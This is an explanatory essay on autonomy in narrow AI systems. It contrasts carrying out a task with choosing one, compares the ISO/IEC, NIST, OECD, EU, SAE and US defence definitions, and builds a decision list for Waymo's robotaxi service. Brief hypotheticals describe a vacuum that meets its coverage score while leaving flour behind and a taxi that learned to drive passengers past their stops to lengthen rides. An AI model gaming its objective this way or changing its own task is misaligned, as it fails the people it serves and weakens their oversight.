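# Autonomy in narrow AI systems: carrying out a task and choosing the task

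## Narrow AI and the two meanings of "autonomous"

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence for a defined task or a small set of tasks, such as recognising faces in photographs, playing chess or steering a vacuum cleaner around a flat. Some narrow systems run for months without anyone touching them, and people usually call them autonomous. The word can mean that a system carries out its task without human involvement (execution autonomy) or that it chooses, changes or drops its own task (task-setting autonomy). A chess program has only execution autonomy, because it can play a whole game without help but cannot decide to play draughts instead.

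### What makes a system narrow

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines narrow AI as a type of AI system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem". General AI handles "a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". Both definitions depend on the standard's definition of an AI system, which is an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". By definition, then, people supply the objectives of every AI system, whether narrow or general. Under a strict reading, a product that picked its own objectives would not be an AI system, so the definition is not evidence of how any particular machine gets its objectives.

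The standard doesn't explain why some systems are narrow, but *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) attributes it to how they are trained. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve a score. In image recognition, the network outputs a probability for each possible label, the score depends on the probability given to the correct label, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Developers who train a network this way for one task, or a few, get a narrow system, and they have to train it again if they want it to do something new. A chess network, for example, can't read X-rays at all, because none of its outputs would count as a reading.

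Aguirre thinks developers could probably construct a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, and train a narrow system to beat people at it. He also points out that the scope and general behaviour of such systems are known in advance, though their results may surprise everyone. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, since anyone who could foresee them could beat it, but it does nothing except play chess. This matters for autonomy because people readily mistake surprising results for independence, even when the system has stayed within its task.

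Chatbots are hard to classify under this definition. Developers train language models largely to predict words, and some people have called the models narrow because that sounds like one task. Aguirre calls this misleading, since predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a general system. The classification therefore depends on what the finished system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same test when it reserves "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

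Sorting AI systems into only "narrow" and "general" is arguably too coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier scheme for treating generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels, the highest covering the full range of human cognitive tasks. A car's navigation system that also reads road signs and answers the driver's questions would be hard to classify as either narrow or general. The classification matters little here, because one can ask who chose a system's task however general the system is. The question is easier to answer for narrow systems because they have few possible tasks.

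### Task, objective, method and action

The task is what somebody wants a system to get done. For a robot vacuum, that is a clean floor, and the owner sets the task by buying the machine, choosing the rooms and picking the hour. The objective is the score used to judge the machine's outputs during training or search, and the makers choose it. They might reward floor area covered per battery charge and subtract something for each collision, or reward the weight of dust in the bin. The method is how the machine gets from sensor readings to movement. It might build a map, divide the map into strips and plan a path along them. Actions are the individual outputs, such as a left turn at a chair leg or a second pass over the rug, and the vacuum chooses them during the run, while its owner is at work.

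A cleaning robot's task and objective can differ without anyone noticing. If its makers score it on area covered, it may pass once over spilled flour, leave some behind, and still score perfectly. The owner, who wanted the flour gone, doesn't see the score.

ISO/IEC's introduction warns that words such as "decisions" and "understanding" are not meant to anthropomorphise AI systems, and "decides" has a similarly limited meaning here. The vacuum decides something if its software determines the output during operation, from its own inputs, without a person choosing among the options. When its battery runs low and it stops cleaning to return to its charger, the makers wrote the rule it follows and the machine contributes only a reading of the battery level, though to someone watching it appears to have abandoned the job.

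Other documents draw these distinctions differently, which causes confusion. ISO/IEC uses "task" for an action that a goal requires, such as classification or ranking, so the standard's "task" is closer to a method or action than to the result the owner wants, a clean floor. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates an agent's mission, meaning what it is supposed to achieve, from the goals that spell the mission out. Some goals are transient, such as reaching a destination, which a self-driving car completes when it arrives. Others are invariant, such as safety constraints that the car has to respect for the whole trip. Designers can add or modify goals while the mission stays the same, so a log entry reading "new goal" is weak evidence of task-setting autonomy. The vacuum, for example, gets a new goal every time it heads for the charger.

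### Castelfranchi's distinction

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns the means of carrying out a task, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the choice of goals. He was writing about software agents that try to influence one another, and about which design features let an agent keep control of its own beliefs and goals. In a commentary for *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, he described a goal-autonomous system as one guided by its own internal motives, and contrasted it with a system that only executes orders, with some freedom over when and by what means.

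Execution autonomy is what Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy. Task-setting autonomy is close to, but not the same as, his motivational autonomy. He asks whether a system has goals of its own, which invites an argument about whether machines have motives at all. Task-setting autonomy concerns an event one can look for, in which the system itself changes the task.

His other claim is that autonomy is relational. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, gives the full form: X is autonomous from Y, in a context C, as regards realising a given goal. Whether a system is autonomous has no answer until these terms are specified, and changing any of them can change the answer. The vacuum is autonomous from its owner about where to turn, but not from its maker, because an overnight software update can replace the path planner. It also loses its autonomy from the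 owner on a thick rug, where it gets stuck and the owner has to lift it off.

A drone can be autonomous in carrying out a task without being autonomous in choosing it. Its operator enters a set of GPS coordinates, and the drone plans a route, steers around a radio mast, corrects for the wind and arrives. It is autonomous from the operator in choosing the route but has no autonomy in choosing the destination. If it gets its position from satellite signals, it still depends on others for that information. Castelfranchi's commentary treats having one's own sources of information as a further dimension of autonomy, separate from the choice of goals.

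Engineers have already given machines more of the work than this. *AUSPEX* describes an open-source decision-making framework for drones in rescue missions. In one test with a simulated quadcopter, the operator described a target in ordinary language, and a planner that used a language model searched for a sequence of actions and carried them out. Planning took about three seconds, and success depended on the quality of object detection, which was roughly 60 per cent. The operator no longer had to say where to fly, but still set the condition for finishing, which was that the drone had detected the target.

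A planner like this also produces goals that nobody typed in, such as "climb above the trees" or "check the ridge first". In Castelfranchi's list of where goals come from, these are instrumental goals, which come from reasoning and take their value from the end they serve. The ridge matters only because the target might be there, so waypoints and subgoals are part of carrying out the task. Castelfranchi also holds that an agent adopts an order only if it could have violated it and has some motive for complying, whereas a goal written in from outside, with no real choice, is imposed. By that test, the drone doesn't obey its operator in the sense that a pilot obeys orders.

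Whether a choice counts as a means or a goal depends on how the task is described. An operator who tells a drone to fly to a point has chosen its destination, but a drone told to search a valley for a missing hiker picks dozens of destinations itself. The distinction between means and goals therefore works only relative to a stated task. Anyone applying it has to write down the task as the operator actually gave it before looking at what is left for the machine to decide.

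Vague instructions are a harder case. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, describes levels at which the system's main responsibility grows from carrying out tasks to forming them, then to breaking goals into parts, and finally to interpreting the goals. A human owns the goal at every level, but this is a stipulation of the framework, not evidence about how deployed systems behave. At the highest level, if a manager asks for lean stocks and the software works out what "lean" means, the software has some say in what the task is, whoever formally owns the goal.

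### Why a system can have one without the other

Execution autonomy depends on how well a system copes within its operating domain (the conditions it is designed for) and on how much people are willing to let it do without supervision. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls the first self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness. Its example of a mismatch is the early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than NASA allowed. Failure would have been so expensive that a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them.

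Neither ingredient lets a machine choose a different task. If the makers improve the vacuum until it maps every room, never gets stuck and empties its own bin, the owner has almost nothing left to do, but the vacuum's task is the same. Similarly, ordinary training changes a model's weights to raise its score, but doesn't change which score the developers chose. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which is self-sufficient and self-directed at its limited job but doesn't choose the temperature.

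They also observe that in most cases a machine's capabilities are relative to fixed tasks and goals, and they mean this as a warning. Software can perform very well without supervision in the conditions its designers had in mind and then fail badly when the context changes, so a fixed task does not guarantee safe behaviour.

Philosophers have debated how this gap affects responsibility. Robert Sparrow holds that it is hard to find anyone to hold responsible for the deaths an automated weapon causes, because programmers can't fully control or predict it and a commander's orders don't fully determine what it does. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that unpredictability alone doesn't remove human responsibility. Someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm is still responsible for the harm. Humans would escape responsibility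 only if the machine had a significant form of agency of its own, and Nyholm finds that humans initiate, supervise and manage what current automated cars and military robots do.

He builds up to this from a simple example of Philip Pettit's, a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. The robot pursues a goal and responds to its surroundings, so Nyholm grants it a basic kind of agency within a limited domain. As described, it cannot pursue any other goal. Pettit's robot is much like a robot vacuum cleaner, and it shows how little a system needs to act towards a goal without help.

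Aguirre, by contrast, says that autonomy tends to go together with "sovereignty", by which he means being driven mainly by one's own goals, and he finds the idea of an obedient autonomous agent a little strained. He also dismisses as nonsense the claim that AI can't have its own goals. In his view, a system's goal may come directly from its training objective, as winning does for a Go program, from a user's request, or from the system itself. The worry that an autonomous system might pursue its own goals is serious for general-purpose agents, because they can do many things besides the assigned task. It applies much less to the vacuum or the coordinate-following drone, whose possible outputs are nearly all ways of doing one job. Still, if Aguirre is right that machines can form their own goals, whether a system has task-setting autonomy depends on how people built it, and one has to check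 each system separately.

### Steps of an assessment

An assessor first settles which definition of autonomy applies, because the documents differ sharply. ISO/IEC, for example, reserves the word for systems that can modify their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. The assessor then makes a table of every decision in the system's operation, showing who makes it and when, and looks more closely at the decisions that developers settled before the system ran. Published levels of autonomy are more useful after this step than before it, since a level means little until one knows which decisions it measures. Systems that select targets or generate goals need a separate check, as does any unexpected behaviour, to see whether the task actually changed. The assessor can then compare the system with those already used in defence, medicine and trading, consider how task-setting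 relates to catastrophic risk in its case, and note which questions the distinction leaves open.

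## Which definition of autonomy to use

Suppose a driverless taxi works in one mapped city. A passenger types an address into an app, dispatch software gives the trip to a nearby car, and the car plans a route, changes lanes, waits for pedestrians and pulls over at the door. Staff in a control room watch the fleet and can suggest a way round an obstacle if a car gets stuck. The software keeps the car inside the mapped area, and the car can't do any job except driving people to addresses.

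Two engineers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the taxi is autonomous, because it is autonomous under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition but not under ISO/IEC's. An assessor who hasn't settled on a definition will end up arguing about what the word means instead of assessing the car.

### Changing a goal and achieving an assigned one

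ISO/IEC calls a system autonomous if it can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. Most other machines are automated, heteronomous or both. An automated system functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and a heteronomous system operates under external intervention, control or oversight. The taxi is both, since it drives itself in its own city while the dispatcher and the control room constrain it. Elsewhere in the standard, ISO/IEC likewise defines a robot as an automation system and an AI agent as an automated entity, and it says that AI systems have varying levels of "automation", where most other bodies would write "autonomy".

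The wording has some odd consequences. Because a change of domain is enough, a taxi that left its mapped area without approval to avoid a flooded underpass would count as autonomous, even though it was still taking the same passenger to the same address. Because the definition also requires a lack of oversight, a program that rewrote its own goal while an engineer watched the log would not count as autonomous on a strict reading, although a safety team would want to know about it.

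The standard's general AI terms also don't define "goal". Nearly every navigation system is autonomous if a detour counts as a new goal. If only a new overall task counts, almost no product on sale is autonomous. The second reading fits better with ISO/IEC's requirement that people define an AI system's objectives, but an assessor who adopts it should record that choice.

Some readers of the ISO/IEC definition overlook the part about goals. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, cites the definition as an example of treating autonomy as the absence of human oversight. The definition must mean more than that, because a thermostat in an empty house has no oversight and still can't modify its goal. The catalogue's own proposal is more useful, because an assessor can learn little about what a system could do unsupervised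 from how closely people watch it. The proposal treats autonomy as a capability, rated by what a system can do, and rates supervision separately.

ISO/IEC has been revising the standard. A first amendment adds terms on generative AI, and voting on ISO/IEC's draft closed on 18 November 2025, according to a notice from DIN, the German standards institute (*Information technology*, 2025). DIN's entry for a second amendment, also titled *Information technology*, gives a start date of October 2025 but no subject. The first notice mentions no change to the definition of autonomy, but anyone who writes the definition into a contract should check the text in force.

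NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) came from a working group of US agencies and contractors that first met in July 2003 and wrote the early versions for an army robotics programme. The group defined autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, analyse, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned by its human operator(s)", or by another system that communicates with it. Under the framework, a machine is fully autonomous when it completes its mission within a set scope, adapting to changing conditions without human help.

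So for NIST an autonomous machine gets its goal from somebody else, which for ISO/IEC comes close to ruling autonomy out. The taxi is fully autonomous in NIST's sense on an ordinary trip, and semi-autonomous on a trip where the control room has to talk it past a fallen tree. NIST also lets onboard software generate tactical goals and routes, which it files under mission planning and keeps apart from the mission itself, the highest-level task that the machine receives. (A footnote gives the dictionary meaning of autonomy, "self governing", which sits awkwardly beside assigned goals.)

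bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, compares the definitions and concludes that ISO/IEC's contradicts those with predetermined goals. Besides NIST's, it quotes one from acatech, the German academy of engineering, which requires a system to reach a predetermined goal independently and adapt to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. It also raises the question of how a machine's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. That is a fair question about ISO/IEC's definition, since few companies would buy a taxi that might choose a different task.

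Control engineers have a more exact version of NIST's idea. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals and uncertainties if it can achieve those goals by itself despite those uncertainties. The taxi might be autonomous for reaching an address in rain but not in snow. This definition resembles Castelfranchi's view that autonomy is always relative to something, and it gives engineers a claim they can test. But they have to fix the goals before they test the system, so passing the test doesn't show whether the system could replace those goals.

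### Objectives in the OECD and EU texts

Many governments have used the definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as a model. In 2023, member countries changed the definition's phrase "human-defined objectives" to "explicit or implicit objectives".

The OECD explains that an objective may be explicit, when a developer programs it directly, or implicit in a set of rules. The system may also be able to learn new objectives. This is more modest than saying that machines now set their own aims. One of the OECD's examples is a self-driving system that developers program to obey traffic rules. The implicit objective is to protect lives, but the system doesn't "know" that.

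The explanatory memorandum that followed, presented in OECD's *What is AI?*, adds two sources of implicit objectives. Some come from training data, and the engineer may not know what they are. Others aren't fully known in advance, as when a recommender system gradually narrows down what a user likes. Even so, the memorandum holds that the setting of objectives always traces back to a human who started the development process. It acknowledges that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and that some set objectives for other systems, as the dispatch software does for the taxi.

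The claim that every AI system can be traced back to a person is true but weak. Somebody started every AI project, so the claim would hold equally for a self-driving taxi that keeps to its task and for one that had learned to drive passengers past their stops to lengthen the ride. It supports the OECD's position that responsibility ultimately rests with humans, but it doesn't help an assessor find out whether a system's task has changed.

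The memorandum defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated something to it. *Defining AI Agents* cites a shorter definition from a 2026 OECD text, an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. Neither definition mentions who picks the goal. The word "guidance" could cause trouble in practice, because an address typed into an app is arguably guidance.

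The EU's AI Act adopts most of the OECD's definition. It covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which is close to a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023 because readers might think it meant that a single system's autonomy rises and falls. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. Only systems that work solely under full manual control fail this test. A program that needs a person to enter every input passes if it generates an output that nobody exactly specified.

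The taxi easily meets the autonomy condition, and so does a spam filter. Autonomy is required for a system to fall under the Act, but which systems are covered depends mostly on another condition, the ability to infer how to generate outputs. For example, a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by hand-written rules can play a whole game alone, yet the Commission lists it among the systems that may fall outside the definition, because it applies predefined rules and doesn't learn from data.

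The Commission, following the OECD, says a system's objectives can include goals that developers never stated but that can be deduced from its behaviour. These goals may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, much as a robot vacuum's objective differs from its task. On this reading, a system can acquire an objective nobody wrote down without becoming more autonomous in the Commission's sense.

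The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines quote the Act as it stood in July 2025, so a manufacturer should check the quoted wording against the current consolidated text.

### Why SAE J3016 avoids the word

SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes J3016, a standard that supplies much of the car industry's vocabulary, including the six levels of driving automation. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term.

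Part of the complaint about the word "autonomous" is that its meaning has changed. Robotics and AI researchers used it for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". Other people broadened it to cover everything a system does, until it meant the same as "automated". Some people now use it only for cars that can drive anywhere, others use it for every level of driving automation, and some US state laws define it as something in between. The word also doesn't show whether a car relies on other parties for important functions such as collecting data. SAE International would call a car that does so "cooperative".

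The remaining argument comes from law, where autonomy means self-governance. SAE International holds that even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Obedience to commands is a good reason to deny that they govern themselves. But every computer program runs on algorithms, including any program that rewrote its own goals, so if that were enough to rule out self-governance, no machine could ever be autonomous.

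J3016 is more helpful on where the taxi's orders come from. SAE International excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from its definition of the driving task, but accepts that a ride-hailing fleet may automate even the choice of destination, "in accordance with purposes defined by the user". The user here is the dispatcher or dispatching company. For example, fleet software might send an empty taxi to wait near a stadium because it predicts a crowd. No human picked the stadium, but the company decided that its cars should go where the customers are.

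The ban covers only road vehicles. SAE International also has a recommended practice for unmanned systems, *SAE ARP6128*, which builds on NIST's terminology and focuses on autonomy and how to measure it. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent to J3016, and ISO still lists it in its first edition.

### The US defence definition and Roff's objection

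Roff (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examines two definitions of autonomy that appear in US defence documents. Under the minimal definition, for which she cites the Defense Department's 2012 directive on weapons, a system is autonomous if it can act without an operator's intervention. Roff objects that automated systems do this too, so the definition does not clearly separate automation from autonomy. Fire alarms and airbags, two examples from the bidt entry, illustrate the problem because they have long acted without human control.

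Splitting a machine into functions doesn't fix this. It is useful to know that a car parks itself but needs a driver for everything else, but the parking function still counts as autonomous only because no human intervenes. Roff also finds the confusion in official usage. The US road safety regulator described the lowest level on its scale as "no automation" in the heading and "zero autonomy" in the explanation.

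The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, gave the more demanding definition in 2016. Under it, an autonomous system must work out several ways of reaching its goals by itself and choose between them, using what it knows and understands about its surroundings, its own state and the circumstances. This does separate the taxi from a steam train, one of Roff's examples of automation, because the taxi works out several ways past a parked lorry and picks one, while the train follows its track.

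Roff replies that the definition now requires some form of intelligence, which people have never defined well. The taxi has a reading of its battery level and its position on a map, but people will disagree about whether that means it understands itself. An assessor can avoid most of this disagreement by testing whether the system builds options that nobody listed, and whether its choice among them depends on its own estimate of the situation. Even so, the Board's definition concerns courses of action towards goals and doesn't require the system to choose the goals, so it distinguishes systems only by their execution autonomy.

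### Giving oneself a law

The oldest meaning is the most demanding. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) traces the word to the Greek *autonomia*, giving oneself the law, and reports the philosophical view that autonomy is the ability to decide the goal of one's own action. It concludes from this that autonomy in AI involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. That doesn't follow, because the taxi makes most of its trips without human intervention but doesn't decide its own goals.

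The slip matters because the paper's title uses "fully autonomous" to mean AI that is at the third of three levels and lacks responsible human oversight. In NIST's vocabulary, the term would include systems nobody is campaigning against, such as a robot vacuum that cleans a flat without help.

*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak from strong autonomy. These are close to execution and task-setting autonomy, except that a strongly autonomous agent can also define its own values and revise its standards of judgment. The paper then places the two on a continuous spectrum, which is harder to accept, because learning to drive in snow doesn't bring a self-driving taxi any closer to choosing its own destinations.

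In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on AI ethics, the philosopher Michael Wheeler explains self-governance as control over oneself. An agent can have this without controlling everything that affects it. A footballer taking a free kick can't control the wind but can allow for it, and the kick is still the footballer's own. Wheeler then borrows from Margaret Boden, who thinks a system's autonomy depends on how far its own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the system rather than from external design, and how far it can reflect on them and change them.

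Autonomy comes in degrees on Boden's account, and the taxi scores low. Its driving software may have learned from millions of miles of driving, but if every car in the fleet runs the same frozen copy, no car has a history of its own that makes it behave differently from the others. The taxi also probably follows an architecture that engineers designed, and nothing in it inspects or rewrites that architecture. Wheeler considers even a high score insufficient for the kind of autonomy in stories about rebellious superintelligence. That kind would require an agent that arrives at its own life-plan and adapts it from experience. Whether a machine could do this is a separate and much harder question.

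### The taxi under each definition

The facts about the taxi are the same in every row of the table.

| Source of the definition | What makes a system autonomous | Verdict on the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | It can change its own goal or domain of use, free of outside control | Not autonomous; automated and heteronomous |
| NIST | It achieves assigned goals through its own sensing, planning and acting | Autonomous |
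| OECD | It learns or acts without human involvement, to some degree | Autonomous to a high degree |
| EU AI Act, as read by the European Commission | It has some independence from human involvement | Passes, as a spam filter does |
| SAE International | No definition; J3016 avoids the word | A vehicle operated by an automated driving system |
| US defence, minimal approach | It acts without an operator's intervention | Autonomous, as an airbag is |
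| US Defense Science Board | It composes and selects courses of action from its understanding of the situation | Probably autonomous |
| Philosophy | It gives itself its own law or goals | Not autonomous |

### Matching the definition to the purpose

A company that wants to know whether the AI Act applies to its product has to use the Act's own definition. The low threshold makes sense for a law that has to cover many kinds of software, and the Commission expects most AI systems to face no requirements under the Act anyway. But knowing that a system is "autonomous" in this sense gives a safety engineer almost no useful information. EU product law also isn't uniform. The bidt entry quotes the 2023 Machinery Regulation, under which mobile machinery is autonomous if it has a mode that ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. As bidt points out,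 a machine would then stop being autonomous once a safety function was no longer guaranteed, although it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe.

For engineering, NIST's definition is the best, preferably with the goals and uncertainties written out as in the control engineers' version. A team can test whether the taxi reaches its addresses at night, in rain and with a blocked camera, and can count how often the control room has to help. NIST's working group wrote the definition for unmanned systems in physical environments, so it fits a trading program less well. Road vehicle engineers should follow J3016 and avoid the word "autonomy", since their colleagues, regulators and customers will each understand it differently.

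Risk analysis needs to ask ISO/IEC's question, whether a system can change its goal or leave its intended domain, because a system that can do so could cause kinds of harm that nobody planned for. I would drop the clause about oversight, since an assessor should record any change a system makes to its own goal, whether or not somebody was watching. The main danger is that other people may misread the answer. A weapon that finds and attacks targets without help may still be "not autonomous" under ISO/IEC's definition, and a manager who sees only those two words may underestimate the risk. Wheeler suggests that systems with this milder kind of autonomy, to which people are already handing over control, are arguably the more pressing concern.

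An assessor can avoid choosing a definition by stating how far the system carries out its task without help and whether it can choose the task, without calling it "autonomous". For the taxi, the assessor might write: "Drives assigned trips inside the mapped area without human help, except for occasional advice from the control room; cannot change its task or leave the area." An engineer who follows NIST and one who follows ISO/IEC could both accept that description.

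## Listing the decisions and who makes each one

An assessor who writes that a taxi "cannot change its task" should be able to show that this is true. The simplest way is a decision list, a table of every decision in the system's operation, with columns for who makes it, when, and who can overrule it. The assessor defines what counts as the system, lists the decisions, from whether the system should run at all to individual movements, and then fills in the other columns.

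Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a good worked example because regulators, crash investigators and a US senator have put much of the detail on record.

### Where the system ends

People use the name "Waymo" for the company, its driving software and any one of its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a Waymo tried to overtake police on a freeway and that Waymo removed freeway trips from its network. Software decided to overtake, while people at the company decided to end the trips. A list that named "Waymo" as the decider for both would not show this difference.

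The assessor can define the system as the driving model, the whole vehicle, or the vehicle together with its dispatch software and remote staff. If a car sends a remote worker a query about whether a traffic light is out, the system needed outside help if it is defined as the vehicle alone, but not if it includes the taxi service's remote staff.

Some of the public argument about robotaxis arises because people apply the word "autonomous" to different things. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, was referring to the system on board when he told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it is "fully autonomous". (Markey's office published McNamara's letter in the same file as Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), a similar reply from a self-driving lorry company.) Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, was referring to the whole service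 when he said "it is not autonomous driving", because people behind the scenes help the cars (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

The safest choice is to draw the boundary around the whole service and name the responsible component in each row. An assessor who later cares only about the car can treat the staff as outside the system, but can't recover rows that nobody wrote down. The boundary may have to include part of another company. In Austin and Atlanta, for example, Waymo's passengers book through Uber (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

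SAE International's J3016 has a useful checklist of the work done outside the car to run a driverless fleet. It includes checking that cars are ready for the road, authorising trips, providing remote assistance, dealing with the police and doing repairs. The word "dispatch" can mislead, because in J3016 it means putting a car into service by switching on its automated driving system, whereas a taxi firm dispatches a car by sending it to an address.

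### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

J3016 also sorts driving decisions into three kinds, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour. Strategic decisions concern the trip, such as whether, when and where to go and which route to take. Tactical decisions concern handling the car in traffic, such as whether to overtake and how fast to drive. Operational decisions are the split-second corrections to steering and braking that a practised driver makes without thinking.

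SAE International's "dynamic driving task" includes the tactical and operational decisions but not the strategic ones. The levels of driving automation in J3016 apply only to this task, so a car could reach the highest level without choosing where to go.

A decision that J3016 classes as "strategic" can be about how to carry out a task rather than what the task is. J3016 treats the choice of route as strategic even when navigation software makes it, but a taxi that picks its own way to a passenger's address is only choosing how to get there. An assessor can use the three labels to find decisions, but has to compare each decision with the task as the passenger gave it to see which ones set the task.

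One way to find the decisions is to follow a single car through a working day, from leaving the depot to coming back, and then repeat the day with a flood, a crash or a lost phone signal. Each trip involves thousands of operational decisions, so they need grouping. Two decisions can share a row if the same party makes them at the same stage and the same people can overrule them.

A fixed rule, like the one that sends a robot vacuum back to its charger, counts as the developers' decision, even if the machine applies it two years later. The column for overruling needs more care, because some people can command a car and others can only advise it. SAE International calls it remote driving when a distant human steers or brakes in real time, and remote assistance when the human only supplies information or advice.

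Companies differ on this point, so an assessor can't reuse one company's list for another. McNamara told Markey that Waymo doesn't use remote drivers. Tesla told him that its remote operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies from seven companies.

### A decision list for Waymo

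Waymo's recalls in late November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company was providing more than half a million rides a week and operated in 13 areas of the United States. Herger gives Bloomberg's estimates of the size of each area, which range from 130 square kilometres in Dallas to more than 900 in Phoenix. By these estimates, twelve of the areas totalled at least 3,850 square kilometres at the start of September. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles more (about 650 square kilometres) in five areas in late October.

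The most recent published staffing figure is from February 2026, when the fleet had 3,000 vehicles. About 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, or one for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents worked in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown by half, so the ratio may have changed.

Waymo decides where its cars may drive, and state regulators can overrule it. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, although no other state had told it to. Its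 recall also removes the cars' ability to use freeways as an interim remedy. The software was choosing lanes badly, and people responded temporarily by changing a different decision on the list, the service area.

The company also decides whether to run the service on a given day. On 18 November 2026 it monitored a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area, reduced the number of cars on the road and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to the incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by then several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Under J3016, the driving system judges when a change in conditions means that it has to stop, so a car can decide by itself to stop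 at a flooded street, but it can't suspend the service.

On the road, the software on board makes the decisions. Remote agents answer requests from the cars but don't watch them continuously, and the software can reject their suggestions. McNamara gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo has also built a tool that would let a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

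| Decision | Who decides | When | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the service runs | Waymo's managers | Day by day | State regulators |
| Service area and types of road | Waymo's managers | Usually weeks or months ahead | State regulators |
| Which car makes the pick-up, and where empty cars wait | Dispatch software | Before the trip | Waymo's staff; the passenger can cancel |
| Destination | Passenger | At booking | Waymo, by not serving the address |
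| Route | Routing software | At the start, and again if conditions change | Waymo's managers, by closing roads to the fleet |
| Lane | Driving software | During the trip | Remote agents can suggest a path, which the software can refuse |
| Speed | Driving software, within the posted limit | Continuously | Nobody in real time |
| Yielding | Driving software | Within moments | Police officers; remote agents can answer questions |
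| Calling for help | Driving software | When a situation is ambiguous | Nobody in real time; developers can change the software |
| Stopping | Driving software | During the trip | Waymo's staff, who can tell the fleet to park |
| What counts as good driving | Waymo's developers | Before a software release | Lawmakers and safety regulators |

The last column shows who is supposed to be able to overrule each decision, and the assessor should check whether the override works. For example, police officers can direct traffic by hand, but Waymo's other November recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The company was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

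The entry for stopping also covers more than one situation. If a car loses its connection to the remote staff, it can find a place to pull over by itself. But after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave it directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An assessor interested in crashes would give that situation its own row.

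### Why the tally doesn't measure autonomy

Software decides seven of the eleven rows, people at Waymo decide three, and the passenger decides one. Software's share, 64 per cent, depends on how the assessor divides the decisions, so it doesn't measure how autonomous the taxi is. If the assessor had split speed into separate rows for queues, junctions and open roads, software would have nine rows out of thirteen, or 69 per cent, and the taxi would be the same. A strict rule for grouping decisions would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the rows equally important.

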